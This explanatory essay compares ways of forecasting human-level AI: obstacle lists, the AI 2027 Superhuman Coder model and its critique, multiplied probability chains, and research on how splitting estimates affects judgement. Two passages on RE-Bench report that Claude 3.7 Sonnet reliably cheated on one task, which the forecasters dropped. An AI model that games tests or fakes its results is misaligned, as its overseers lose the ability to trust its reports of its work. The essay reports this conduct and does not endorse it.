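| Speed | GPT-5 was slower than people at some tasks involving images, sound or computer use | Business as usual |
| Not inventing facts | GPT-5 made up answers to over 30% of a set of obscure questions; Claude models did so far less | Business as usual |
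| Learning from experience | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

They put none of the obstacles in the paradigm-shift category, and they forecast a date for the whole rather than a time for each obstacle. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% on the profile by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

"Business as usual" covers very different kinds of evidence. For spatial reasoning, the estimate can extend a trend. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o and scored 27 points higher, and at that rate the remaining 18 points would take another ten months. For the physical world there is no trend, and Khoja and Hiscott rely on the observation that general progress tends to improve everything. For hearing, a small company had already done better than the large ones, which only had to make it a priority.

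The date depends mostly on when AI can learn from experience, which they call the most uncertain item on the list. They expect a single standard breakthrough to be enough, but they can't say when it will come, and one earlier example is too little to show how long such breakthroughs take.

Models seem to have mostly overcome at least one of these obstacles. In 2025 Khoja and Hiscott wrote that models were still below human level on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and suspected that the models had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. Less than a year later GPT-6 Astra beat people on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3, though the notes it kept only worked around its lack of lasting memory. Nobody has published a full set of new scores for the other obstacles. In a later note on the article, Khoja said that newer models had increased his confidence in the forecast, but he left both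 dates unchanged.

### Hanson's fraction of progress

The economist Robin Hanson instead asks people who have worked in one subfield of AI for about twenty years what fraction of the distance to human level it has covered in that time. When he reported the results in 2012, the typical answer was 5 to 10%, and most of the specialists had seen no acceleration. The method is attractive because specialists only have to judge progress they have seen, and don't need to know what obstacles remain.

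Suppose a specialist in machine translation answers that the field has covered 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. At that rate, the remaining 90% will take 180 more years. An answer of 5% gives 380 years.

This extrapolation assumes that the specialist can tell how far away human level is, which is hard when no machine has reached it. It also assumes that the last tenth of the distance is no harder than the first, that progress in one subfield won't suddenly help another, and, most importantly, that speed is constant. If progress in translation had been doubling every decade, the 10% would have been 3.3% in the first decade and 6.7% in the second. The next three decades would add 13%, 27% and 53%, more than the remaining 90%, so human level would be just under 30 years away. The specialists' impression that progress wasn't accelerating therefore matters much more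 than whether they answered 5% or 10%.

That impression was misleading. Language models brought rapid progress to translation, conversation and several other subfields at once, using a general method that most specialists in those subfields had not been working on.

The same arithmetic gives very different results on newer data. GPT-4 scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57%. At that rate an AI would reach 95% in September 2028, which is close to Khoja's median. Hanson's method of extrapolating each domain separately gives a different answer. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 in storing memories, retrieving them or speed, so in those three domains a straight line never reaches human level. Neither answer is much use by itself. The average hides the obstacles on which there has been no progress, and forecasters still have to guess how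 long those will take because they have no rate to extrapolate.

### From a benchmark to a Superhuman Coder

The "benchmarks and gaps" model in *Timelines Forecast* is the most thorough attempt to make those guesses one by one. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built it with the forecasting company FutureSearch, and it accompanied AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. The model forecasts when a Superhuman Coder (SC) will arrive. An AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the SC as it has human research engineers. Each copy would do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, though people could still decide what to research.

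The model starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A typical task is to make a piece of code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. After eight hours of work the median human scored 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI at the time, scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, roughly the average score they expected from the best human.

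To estimate when AI scores would saturate, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, which suggested 2026. Each forecaster then chose a range. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, with a median near the end of 2026. Jurkovic's interval ended in November 2026, with a median early that year.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be far from an SC, because the benchmark's tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored. Lifland and Jurkovic described six gaps between such an AI and an SC, and added a seventh for anything they had missed. They gave each gap a milestone that shows, at least in principle, when AI has crossed it. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones and adds a new requirement, so AI must reach them in order and the times can be added together.

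The table gives each forecaster's median in months, with the 80% interval in brackets. A month here means a month of AI progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | What the AI must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
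| Feedback loops | No tests supplied, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
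| Everything else | Whatever remains before an SC | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

(The sum of the medians is only a rough guide to the median of the total, which is higher when the ranges are this lopsided.)

### Where the months come from

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland estimated that an AI which had just saturated RE-Bench would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours. The milestone requires the same success rate on tasks of between two weeks and a month. Reaching two weeks takes about five doublings, or 15 months at three months per doubling. The simulation, which draws all these quantities from wide ranges, gives 18 months. For comparison, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, according to the Forecasting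 Research Institute.

For engineering complexity, Lifland treated the jump to bigger codebases as a fourfold increase in code length, or two more doublings. That would take six months, which he halved to three because nothing else about the task gets harder. Schwarz, of FutureSearch, objects that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of half a million is a different kind of job, so a trend from smaller jobs may not extend to it. AI companies might also need to create artificial examples of such changes to train on, and getting that to work would take time.

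The largest disagreement is about feedback. On RE-Bench an AI can make many attempts and let the scoring function pick the best one, but few real projects come with a scoring function. Lifland estimated that taking this help away would cost 1 to 18 months of progress, and that doing so covers only 5 to 50% of the distance to tasks that are really hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by a factor of 2 to 10. He then multiplied by 10 to 50%, because an AI that can complete month-long projects will already have learned to cope with a good deal of poor feedback. OpenAI's o3-mini combined the three ranges for him and got roughly 0.8 to 45 months. (If taking the help away covers only 5% of the distance, the factor should go up to 20. With that correction the middle of the three ranges works out at six months, which is the median Lifland used.)

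Schwarz doubts that long projects teach an AI to manage without feedback to that extent. If a task takes people six months, checking an AI's attempt or producing a training example may take them about as long, so developers can't repeat these steps quickly. FutureSearch also noted that the AI agents in the RE-Bench study consulted the scoring function about ten times as often per hour as human experts did.

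Jurkovic and Lifland expected the cost and speed gap to close quickly because the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling by a median factor of about 50 a year, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI. FutureSearch expected a factor closer to ten. A thirtyfold fall in cost takes ten months at the faster rate and 18 months at the slower one.

All of the forecasters thought parallel projects and specialization would add little time, because by that stage the AI would already be able to handle huge codebases without tests, and most of those skills would carry over.

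### Adjusting for AI that speeds up research

The gaps are measured in months at the 2024 pace of progress, but progress should speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. By the time RE-Bench is saturated, they expect algorithms to be improving 5 to 60% faster than in 2024. By the time a superhuman coder (SC) arrives, Lifland's median estimate is that algorithms will be improving 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and Jurkovic's is 5.5 times.

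At a multiplier of 8.5, overall progress is (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75, times as fast, so a gap that would have taken a month at the old speed takes about six days. The multiplier grows exponentially from its starting value to its final one as the AI crosses the gaps. The last gaps therefore take much less calendar time than their estimates in the table. The speed depends on what fraction of the total the AI has crossed, so adding a month to any gap's estimate delays the SC by the same amount.

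The simulation also makes some smaller adjustments. It halves the growth in computing power from 2029, because companies may not be able to keep raising their spending, and slows human-driven research in a similar way if no SC has arrived by about 2028. It then subtracts about a month because companies have better models in-house than those they have released.

Each run of the simulation draws a saturation date and a length for every gap. The lengths come from lognormal distributions, which are never negative and have a long right tail. The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two ends of its 80% interval, so an interval of 0.8 to 45 months has a median of √(0.8 × 45), or 6 months. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, so a run with one unusually long gap tends to have others. The program adds up the gaps, converts the total into calendar time using the speed-ups, and records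 the date. The forecast is the median date from thousands of runs.

| Forecaster | Median from the model (80% interval) | Median after other considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 |

The last column allows for things outside the model, such as wars and government restrictions.

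Lifland and FutureSearch agreed on when RE-Bench would be saturated, and FutureSearch had the shortest time-horizon gap of the three. For the other gaps, FutureSearch's medians add up to 62 months and Lifland's to 24.5 months. So the difference between FutureSearch's 2032 and Lifland's 2028 comes largely from the gaps with the least data, where the forecasters relied mostly on judgement. Jurkovic arrived at 2027 by expecting saturation most of a year earlier than Lifland and by giving shorter times for most of the gaps, especially feedback.

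### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model after reading its code. titotal found that the code never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used saturation dates that the forecasters had entered themselves, and Lifland's range was much wider than the curve implied. The curve was also less informative than it looked, because Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve showed that AI had nearly reached it already.

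Lifland defended the assumed ceiling, since METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and it makes little sense to fit a curve that stops at half that. He's right, and titotal didn't believe the alternative curve either. But Lifland accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons. The forecasters therefore used judgement to choose the starting point that the "benchmarks" half of the model provides.

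titotal also ran the speed-up formula backwards. For 2022 it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, as though AI tools had been slowing research down. This led to a real error in the code. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the authors' reply from December 2025, explains that Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed, which is the multiplier minus one. With a starting value of 1.1 and a final value of 8.5, the extra speed halfway through should be the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, which makes the multiplier 1.87. The code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5 instead and got 3.06. At the halfway point, a month's worth of 2024 progress would take 15 days with the error and 21 without it. Correcting it moves the median about nine months later.

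A mistake like this matters because the speed-ups have a large effect on the forecast. When titotal turned them off in Lifland's version, the median forecast date was four years later.

titotal had less to say about the gaps, except that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them against data. Lifland and Jurkovic largely agree. They acknowledge that there are no benchmarks yet that could show when AI has crossed each gap, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They also corrected Lifland's reasoning about cost and speed. He should have asked how many copies of the AI a company could run at the required speed, and doing so would have given either 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, instead of 6.9 months.

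Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, which moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030. More than half of the change came from allowing for diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. All of these corrections point to a later date. That could be chance, but it would also happen if the forecasters had checked results that gave surprisingly late dates more carefully than those that gave early ones.

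The broader dispute is about whether such a model is worth having. titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and that its complexity makes guesses look like research. The authors replied that the alternative is intuition alone, which is worse than intuition plus a model. Both sides are partly right. The model's forecasts can't be more reliable than the guesses that go into them, and a reader who saw only the graphs could easily have missed how much was guesswork. But a model can be checked for errors in a way that intuition can't, and titotal found the interpolation error only because Lifland had published the code.

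The model also seems to have changed its makers' minds. Lifland said it had shifted his dates and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi instead attributes Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 to events since publication. Both may have contributed.

### Gaps that nobody has listed

Any list of obstacles may also be incomplete, because developers often discover an obstacle only after overcoming the one before it, as they did with driverless cars. Similarly, AI progress on tasks that are easy to evaluate has repeatedly surprised Lifland, but its effect on real work has been smaller than he would have expected.

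The seventh gap is supposed to cover obstacles that the six named gaps miss. It makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Schwarz's main candidate for a missing obstacle is communication. A team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the parts, and none of the six named gaps directly covers those decisions.

These allowances look small if new obstacles keep appearing. But engineers sometimes find a way around a listed obstacle, in which case the forecast includes time that wasn't needed. An SC is also a fairly narrow target, with less room for surprises than human-level AI, which must also handle every other kind of cognitive work.

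The work on RE-Bench had already revealed a possible obstacle missing from the list. METR couldn't get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attempt one of the tasks without cheating, so Lifland and Jurkovic left that task out. A company could hardly hand over all its coding to a system that fakes its results, yet none of their six named gaps concerns whether an AI does the work honestly.

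## Combining separate estimates into one date

Lifland and Jurkovic could add the gaps between their milestones because they had defined each milestone to include the ones before it. Most lists of obstacles have no such order. AI companies work on several obstacles at once, so the times overlap, and the resulting date is much earlier than adding them would give.

### Sums and maxima

Suppose a forecaster thinks that three obstacles stand between today's AI and human-level AI: learning from experience, planning over months, and judging its own work when nobody has supplied a test. She gives each a median time of 4 years. She models each time as lognormal with a sigma of 0.8, where sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time, so each has an 80% interval from 1.4 to 11.2 years. Suppose for now that the three times are independent, so a long delay on one would not change her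 estimates for the others.

If researchers can't start on an obstacle until they have overcome the one before it, the times add:

T = T₁ + T₂ + T₃

Adding the three medians gives 12 years, but the median of the total is about 14.5. The total is longer because an obstacle that is solved immediately saves only 4 years relative to its median, while one that proves hard can add 10 or 20, and this could happen with any of the three. These few very long delays also raise the mean for each obstacle to 5.5 years. Means can be added, though medians generally can't, so the mean of the total is 16.5 years.

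If researchers work on all three from today, the last one to fall sets the date:

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃)

Each obstacle has an even chance of being overcome within 4 years, so the chance that all three are is 0.5³, or 12.5%. For the combined chance to reach 50%, each obstacle needs a 79.4% chance of having been overcome, since 0.794³ is about 0.5. This lognormal reaches 79.4% at 7.7 years. The combined median is therefore nearly twice the 4-year estimate for each obstacle, and about half what it would be if the obstacles had to be overcome one after another.

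The choice between parallel and sequential work matters more as the list of obstacles grows. Ten such obstacles would take about 13 years if researchers worked on them all at once, and more than 50 years if they worked on them one at a time.

Real lists include some obstacles that must be overcome in sequence and others that can be worked on in parallel. Suppose AI can't plan over months until it can learn from experience, but researchers can work on self-assessment in the meantime. Then the total time is T = max(T₁ + T₂, T₃), where T₁ and T₂ are the times needed for learning and planning and T₃ is the time needed for self-assessment. The median of T is about 10 years. A forecaster needs something like Cremer and Whittlestone's map of dependencies to know which times to add.

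### Correlation

The three times probably aren't independent. More money, more computing power or one good idea could bring all of them forward, and a war or a collapse in investment could push them all back. The table repeats the example with different correlations between the logarithms of the times. (Lifland and Jurkovic used 0.7 for their gaps.)

| Correlation | Chance that all three fall within 4 years | Median, worked on at once | Median, one after another | 80% interval, one after another |
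|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 7.7 years | 14.5 years | 8 to 28 years |
| 0.7 | 31% | 5.8 years | 12.8 years | 5 to 32 years |
| Perfect | 50% | 4 years | 12 years | 4 to 33 years |

With perfect correlation, the three obstacles all take the same time, so waiting for the last one adds no time and the median returns to 4 years. Adding the medians also gives the right answer in this case if the obstacles are met one after another.

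When obstacles must be overcome one after another, correlation between their times widens the range for the total, because a slow obstacle is less likely to be partly offset by quicker ones. A forecaster who wrongly assumes the times are independent will give a median date that is too late and, when the times add, a range that is too narrow.

### Hidden obstacles, other routes and faster research

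Now suppose there is a fourth obstacle that nobody listed, with the same median and spread as the others and independent of them. If the obstacles come in turn, the median goes from 14.5 years to about 20. If researchers are working on all of them at once, it goes only from 7.7 to 8.9, because the extra obstacle matters only when it is the last to fall. (This assumes that somebody is working on it, which isn't obvious for an obstacle that nobody has noticed.)

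If the fourth obstacle is hard, with a median of 15 years, the date moves to about 17 years away even when all the work happens at once, and the three listed obstacles barely affect it. When obstacles are worked on at the same time, looking for the hardest one is more useful than completing the list.

Engineers may also find a way around an obstacle, as Kokotajlo expects them to do for continual learning. If there are two routes past an obstacle, the time needed to overcome it is the *minimum* of the two routes' times. Suppose each of the three original obstacles has two independent routes, each with a median of 4 years. The chance of overcoming all three within 4 years rises from 12.5% to 42%, and the median drops from 7.7 years to 4.4. A forecaster who has thought of only one route to each ability will therefore predict too late a date, by 3.3 years in this example.

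The order of the obstacles matters if AI speeds up research on the later ones. As a simple example with fixed times, suppose three obstacles would take 2, 4 and 10 years of work at today's speed, and research doubles in speed each time one is overcome.

- If they come in turn with the shortest first, they take 2 + 4/2 + 10/4 = 6.5 years.
- With the longest first, they take 10 + 4/2 + 2/4 = 12.5 years.
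- If researchers work on all three at once, the shortest falls after 2 years and the middle one a year later. The longest has by then had 4 years' worth of work, and the other 6 take a year and a half, for a total of 4.5 years.

Without the speed-up, these would be 16, 16 and 10 years. In the lognormal example, the same doubling cuts the median time for obstacles tackled one after another from 14.5 years to about 8.

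The doubling is generous, since some research can't go much faster however clever the researchers are. Schwarz's six-month tasks are one example, because they are slow to check. If AI can't help with the slowest obstacle, the speed-up barely changes the final date.

### Multiplying probabilities instead of adding times

Forecasters can also pick a year, estimate the chance that each requirement will be met by then, and multiply those chances together. The 12.5% above is the product of three such estimates.

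*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a chain of ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the systems must also be in large-scale use by 2043, and called this "transformative AGI".

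| What must happen by 2043 | Probability, given the rows above | Part of their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Nobody knows how yet, but progress is promising |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take years of practice and feedback |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Brains are far more efficient than today's chips |
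| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | Basic tasks remain unsolved after decades |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | AGI might need 100,000 silicon wafers or a billion |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | Fear over jobs and security would push governments to act |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | An expensive superintelligence might advise slowing down |
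| War doesn't derail it | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could stop most AI chip production |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | Engineered pandemics become more likely |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | One every 200 years or so, with half of them causing a delay |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

The cost of running the AI lowers the combined probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that, either way. They thought that chips were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. Chips would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so AGI would have to need a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. If their uncertainty follows a normal distribution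 on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 17%, close to the 16% they gave.

The five kinds of derailment account for little of the low result. The chance of avoiding all of them is 38%, while the five technical and industrial steps multiply to 1.1%. The strict definition isn't the main cause either. ESPAI's HLMI needs only to be feasible, and the survey assumes no major disruption, so a generous reading would keep just the first four rows, which still multiply to only 2.3%.

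### Whether the chain is fair

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say their own calculation would be unfair if it left out parallel paths or used probabilities that weren't truly conditional, but they deny making either mistake.

The second mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent, which can make the combined estimate far too low. Suppose there are ten steps, and the world is equally likely to be one where AI progress is easy or one where it is hard. Each step independently has a 90% chance of success in the easy world and 26% in the hard one. Someone who doesn't know which world she is in should give any single step a 58% chance. Multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%, about the same as the published figure. But the true chance that all ten succeed is 17%, nearly all of it from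 the easy world.

The chain rule, applied properly, would have given her the right answer. After seeing the first step succeed, she should think the easy world more likely and raise her probability of success to 76% for the second step. If the successes continue, she should raise it to 85% for the third and close to 90% for later ones. These updates are hard to make when she has to imagine the successes because the steps haven't happened yet.

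Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did adjust their estimates on the assumption that AI is well on its way. They expected chip factories and power stations to be built much faster than they otherwise would be, but they also expected a higher risk of regulation and war, because governments would feel threatened. The second adjustment is a fair point against critics who assume that correlation always helps, since success at the early steps can make some of the later ones harder.

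It's less clear that they adjusted the technical steps enough. If AGI runs for under $25 an hour, the most likely reason is that it needs much less computation than they had guessed, so it would also need fewer chips and power stations. Their 46% probability for the growth in production is supposed to allow for this, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it is high enough.

The requirement to learn faster than people also looks too strict. People learn most physical skills within ten years, and in 2023 there were twenty years left before 2043, so slow learning would block AGI only if the algorithms arrived late. Many copies of an AI could also practise at once and pool what they learn. Some jobs do require skills that depend on long sequences of real-world feedback, which extra copies don't shorten, but probably not enough jobs to justify Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40%.

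Small errors in the same direction also compound. If every one of the ten probabilities is a fifth too low, the product is about a tenth of what it should be. If each chance of failure in the table were half as large, so that 60% became 80% and 16% became 58%, the product would be 12%, which is within the range of the judges Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagreed with. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that readers who entered their own numbers would find it hard to get above 10%. That is true for readers who change only one or two numbers, but being somewhat more optimistic about all ten is enough to pass 10%.

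### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticized this form of argument years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using an example from politics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and concluded that Trump's chance was about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied only 25%.

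Yudkowsky described three errors that tend to occur together. People multiply the probabilities of the stages without conditioning each one on the success of earlier stages, and even those who know to do this don't update enough on a success they have only imagined. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome that don't require every stage. They also prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so.

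His third error explains why the chain is hard to repair. To match the market's 74%, someone would have had to give Trump's last two stages about 90% and 80%, which would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about the dangers of overconfidence. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2043 has to give Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps an average of about 93% each. Few people would dare to give ten probabilities that high for future technology, even if they were comfortable with the overall 50%.

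But Trump's success is weak evidence about the method, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimates Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious case, similarly wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped, before anyone called it a fallacy. (Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.) Kaufman also replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one path was much more likely than the others.

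A commenter on the same page accepted that but pointed out that Kaufman's estimates gave about a 3% chance that getting someone frozen and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, something surprising must have happened, such as cryonics becoming big and successful, which would also make revival more likely. Most people can't adjust around thirty probabilities for every such explanation.

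Kaufman is right that some events need several things to go well. Multiplying the conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, and the requirements remain even if a forecaster avoids doing it. HLMI is conjunctive by definition because it covers *every* task. Finding another route helps only if it is another way to do one of those tasks. LEAP's definition is slightly less strict because it allows AI to fail some of the tasks.

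Someone who wants AGI to look likely can use the opposite trick of listing ten independent routes to it and giving each a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 65%. The 10% for each route seems cautious, just as 70% for avoiding war seems generous.

### What splitting does to judgement

The discussion so far takes the separate estimates as given, but splitting up a question may itself change the estimates people give. Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly on more ordinary problems.

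*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the classic experiment. Students saw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing.

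Those who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". In one of the shortened trees, "other" had to cover the missing branches too, so it should have risen to 46.8%. It only doubled. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. (*Expertise* may help more than that result suggests. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little for the missing branches, but they were less biased than people who knew less.)

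In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. A forecaster with a short list of obstacles may similarly underestimate how likely AI is to be delayed at all. An "everything else" entry, like the one in the AI 2027 model, is a sensible precaution, but people give this kind of entry too little weight.

How finely someone divides the list can also affect the forecast. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. Splitting "memory" into storing and retrieving could therefore lengthen a forecast even if nobody had learned anything new about memory.

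Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Spelling out the ways something could happen raises its judged probability, and spelling out the ways the alternative could happen lowers it. For example, people would give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "natural causes". When there are more than two possibilities, the probability people give the whole tends to be less than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts.

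A table of ten required steps lists ten ways for AGI not to arrive by 2043. Support theory implies that this alone should make AGI seem less likely, and that listing ten routes to AGI would make it seem more likely. Neither description is inherently more accurate. A forecaster could write both lists and compare the resulting estimates, which would at least show how much they depend on the wording.

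### Unpacking a task

Time estimates behave similarly. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes a study in which Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. People who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates overall than those who answered directly.

Longer estimates are usually more accurate, because people tend to underestimate how long things will take. But *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reviewed the later studies and found mixed results. Kruger and Evans found that unpacking a task into its parts reduced the bias, while two other teams found that similar methods didn't work. Unpacking seems to help less when a task has few parts, when the parts are easy or when the task is far in the future. Asking people for a detailed plan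 sometimes made them more optimistic, since people plan for things to go well.

Human-level AI has many difficult parts, which should favour unpacking, but it also lies in the future by years or decades.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that unpacking a task into parts can lengthen or shorten time estimates, depending on which parts are mentioned. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format the same dictionary entry on a computer. Students gave shorter estimates when the description mentioned the italics and bold type, which are quick to add, than when it mentioned no parts. They gave the longest estimates when it mentioned the special phonetic characters, which are tedious to add.

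In another of their experiments, 101 students imagined getting ready for a date. Those reminded of an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, estimated that it would take longer than those reminded of a late one, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people imagine the steps ahead of them in more detail than those behind. Reminding people of steps they would have thought of anyway made no difference. So listing well-known obstacles may not change an AI forecast much, while listing unusual ones could make it earlier or later.

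Wiese and colleagues tested a different remedy, planning backwards from the finished task. In all four experiments, this led people to predict later completion than planning forwards did, and in the one that followed up on real tasks, their predictions were also less biased. One reason may be that planning backwards disrupts the story in which each step leads smoothly to the next. A forecaster could try starting from a system that meets the definition of human-level AI and asking what must have come just before, though nobody knows whether the method works for tasks that no one has ever completed.

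### When splitting improved accuracy

The experiments on task length mostly compare one guess with another. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong checked guesses against the truth. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and had them estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. They measured error as a ratio, so someone who is too high or too low by a factor of two scores 2. These are six of the ten:

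| Quantity | True value | Typical error, direct | Typical error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

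Splitting an estimate into parts helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, often a great deal, and hurt with three of the four smaller ones. Of the cases where it hurt, only the estimate of immigrants showed a statistically significant difference by itself. People have little feeling for a number like 24 million, so it helps to work with parts they can grasp. They already have a reasonable feeling for the number of presidents, so splitting only gives them more chances to go wrong.

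The number of years until human-level AI looks more like the smaller quantities. It is very uncertain, but MacGregor and Armstrong's results suggest that uncertainty alone isn't enough to make an estimate worth splitting. When people guessed the number of bank failures directly, the 75th percentile was about forty times the 25th, yet splitting the estimate still seemed to make it worse. The computation that AGI needs, a number with about twenty digits, is a much better candidate for splitting, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had more reason to split that estimate than the whole forecast.

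Multiplying estimates also compounds errors that go in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that if two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The sum of the two would be only 20% too high. This is some reason to prefer adding times to multiplying probabilities, as long as the obstacles come one after another.

MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises forecasters to split a problem in more than one way, combine the results, and use several people's estimates where they can. It recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately, or more confidently, than the whole. Many obstacles to human-level AI probably fail that condition, because nobody has overcome them and few have been measured. The length of task that AI can complete comes closest to meeting that condition, because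 researchers have been measuring such lengths for years.

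## Replacing separate obstacles with a measured trend

Some forecasters use one quantity that should rise as AI overcomes obstacles of any kind, rather than listing the obstacles separately. They decide what value would count as human-level AI or as a milestone on the way, then extend the quantity's past growth to forecast when it will reach that value.

The first trend forecasters used was computing power. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, based on how many operations a second the brain performs, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a brain and got a median date of 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good track record, but now prefers to extrapolate AI's performance on tests.

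### How METR measures a time horizon

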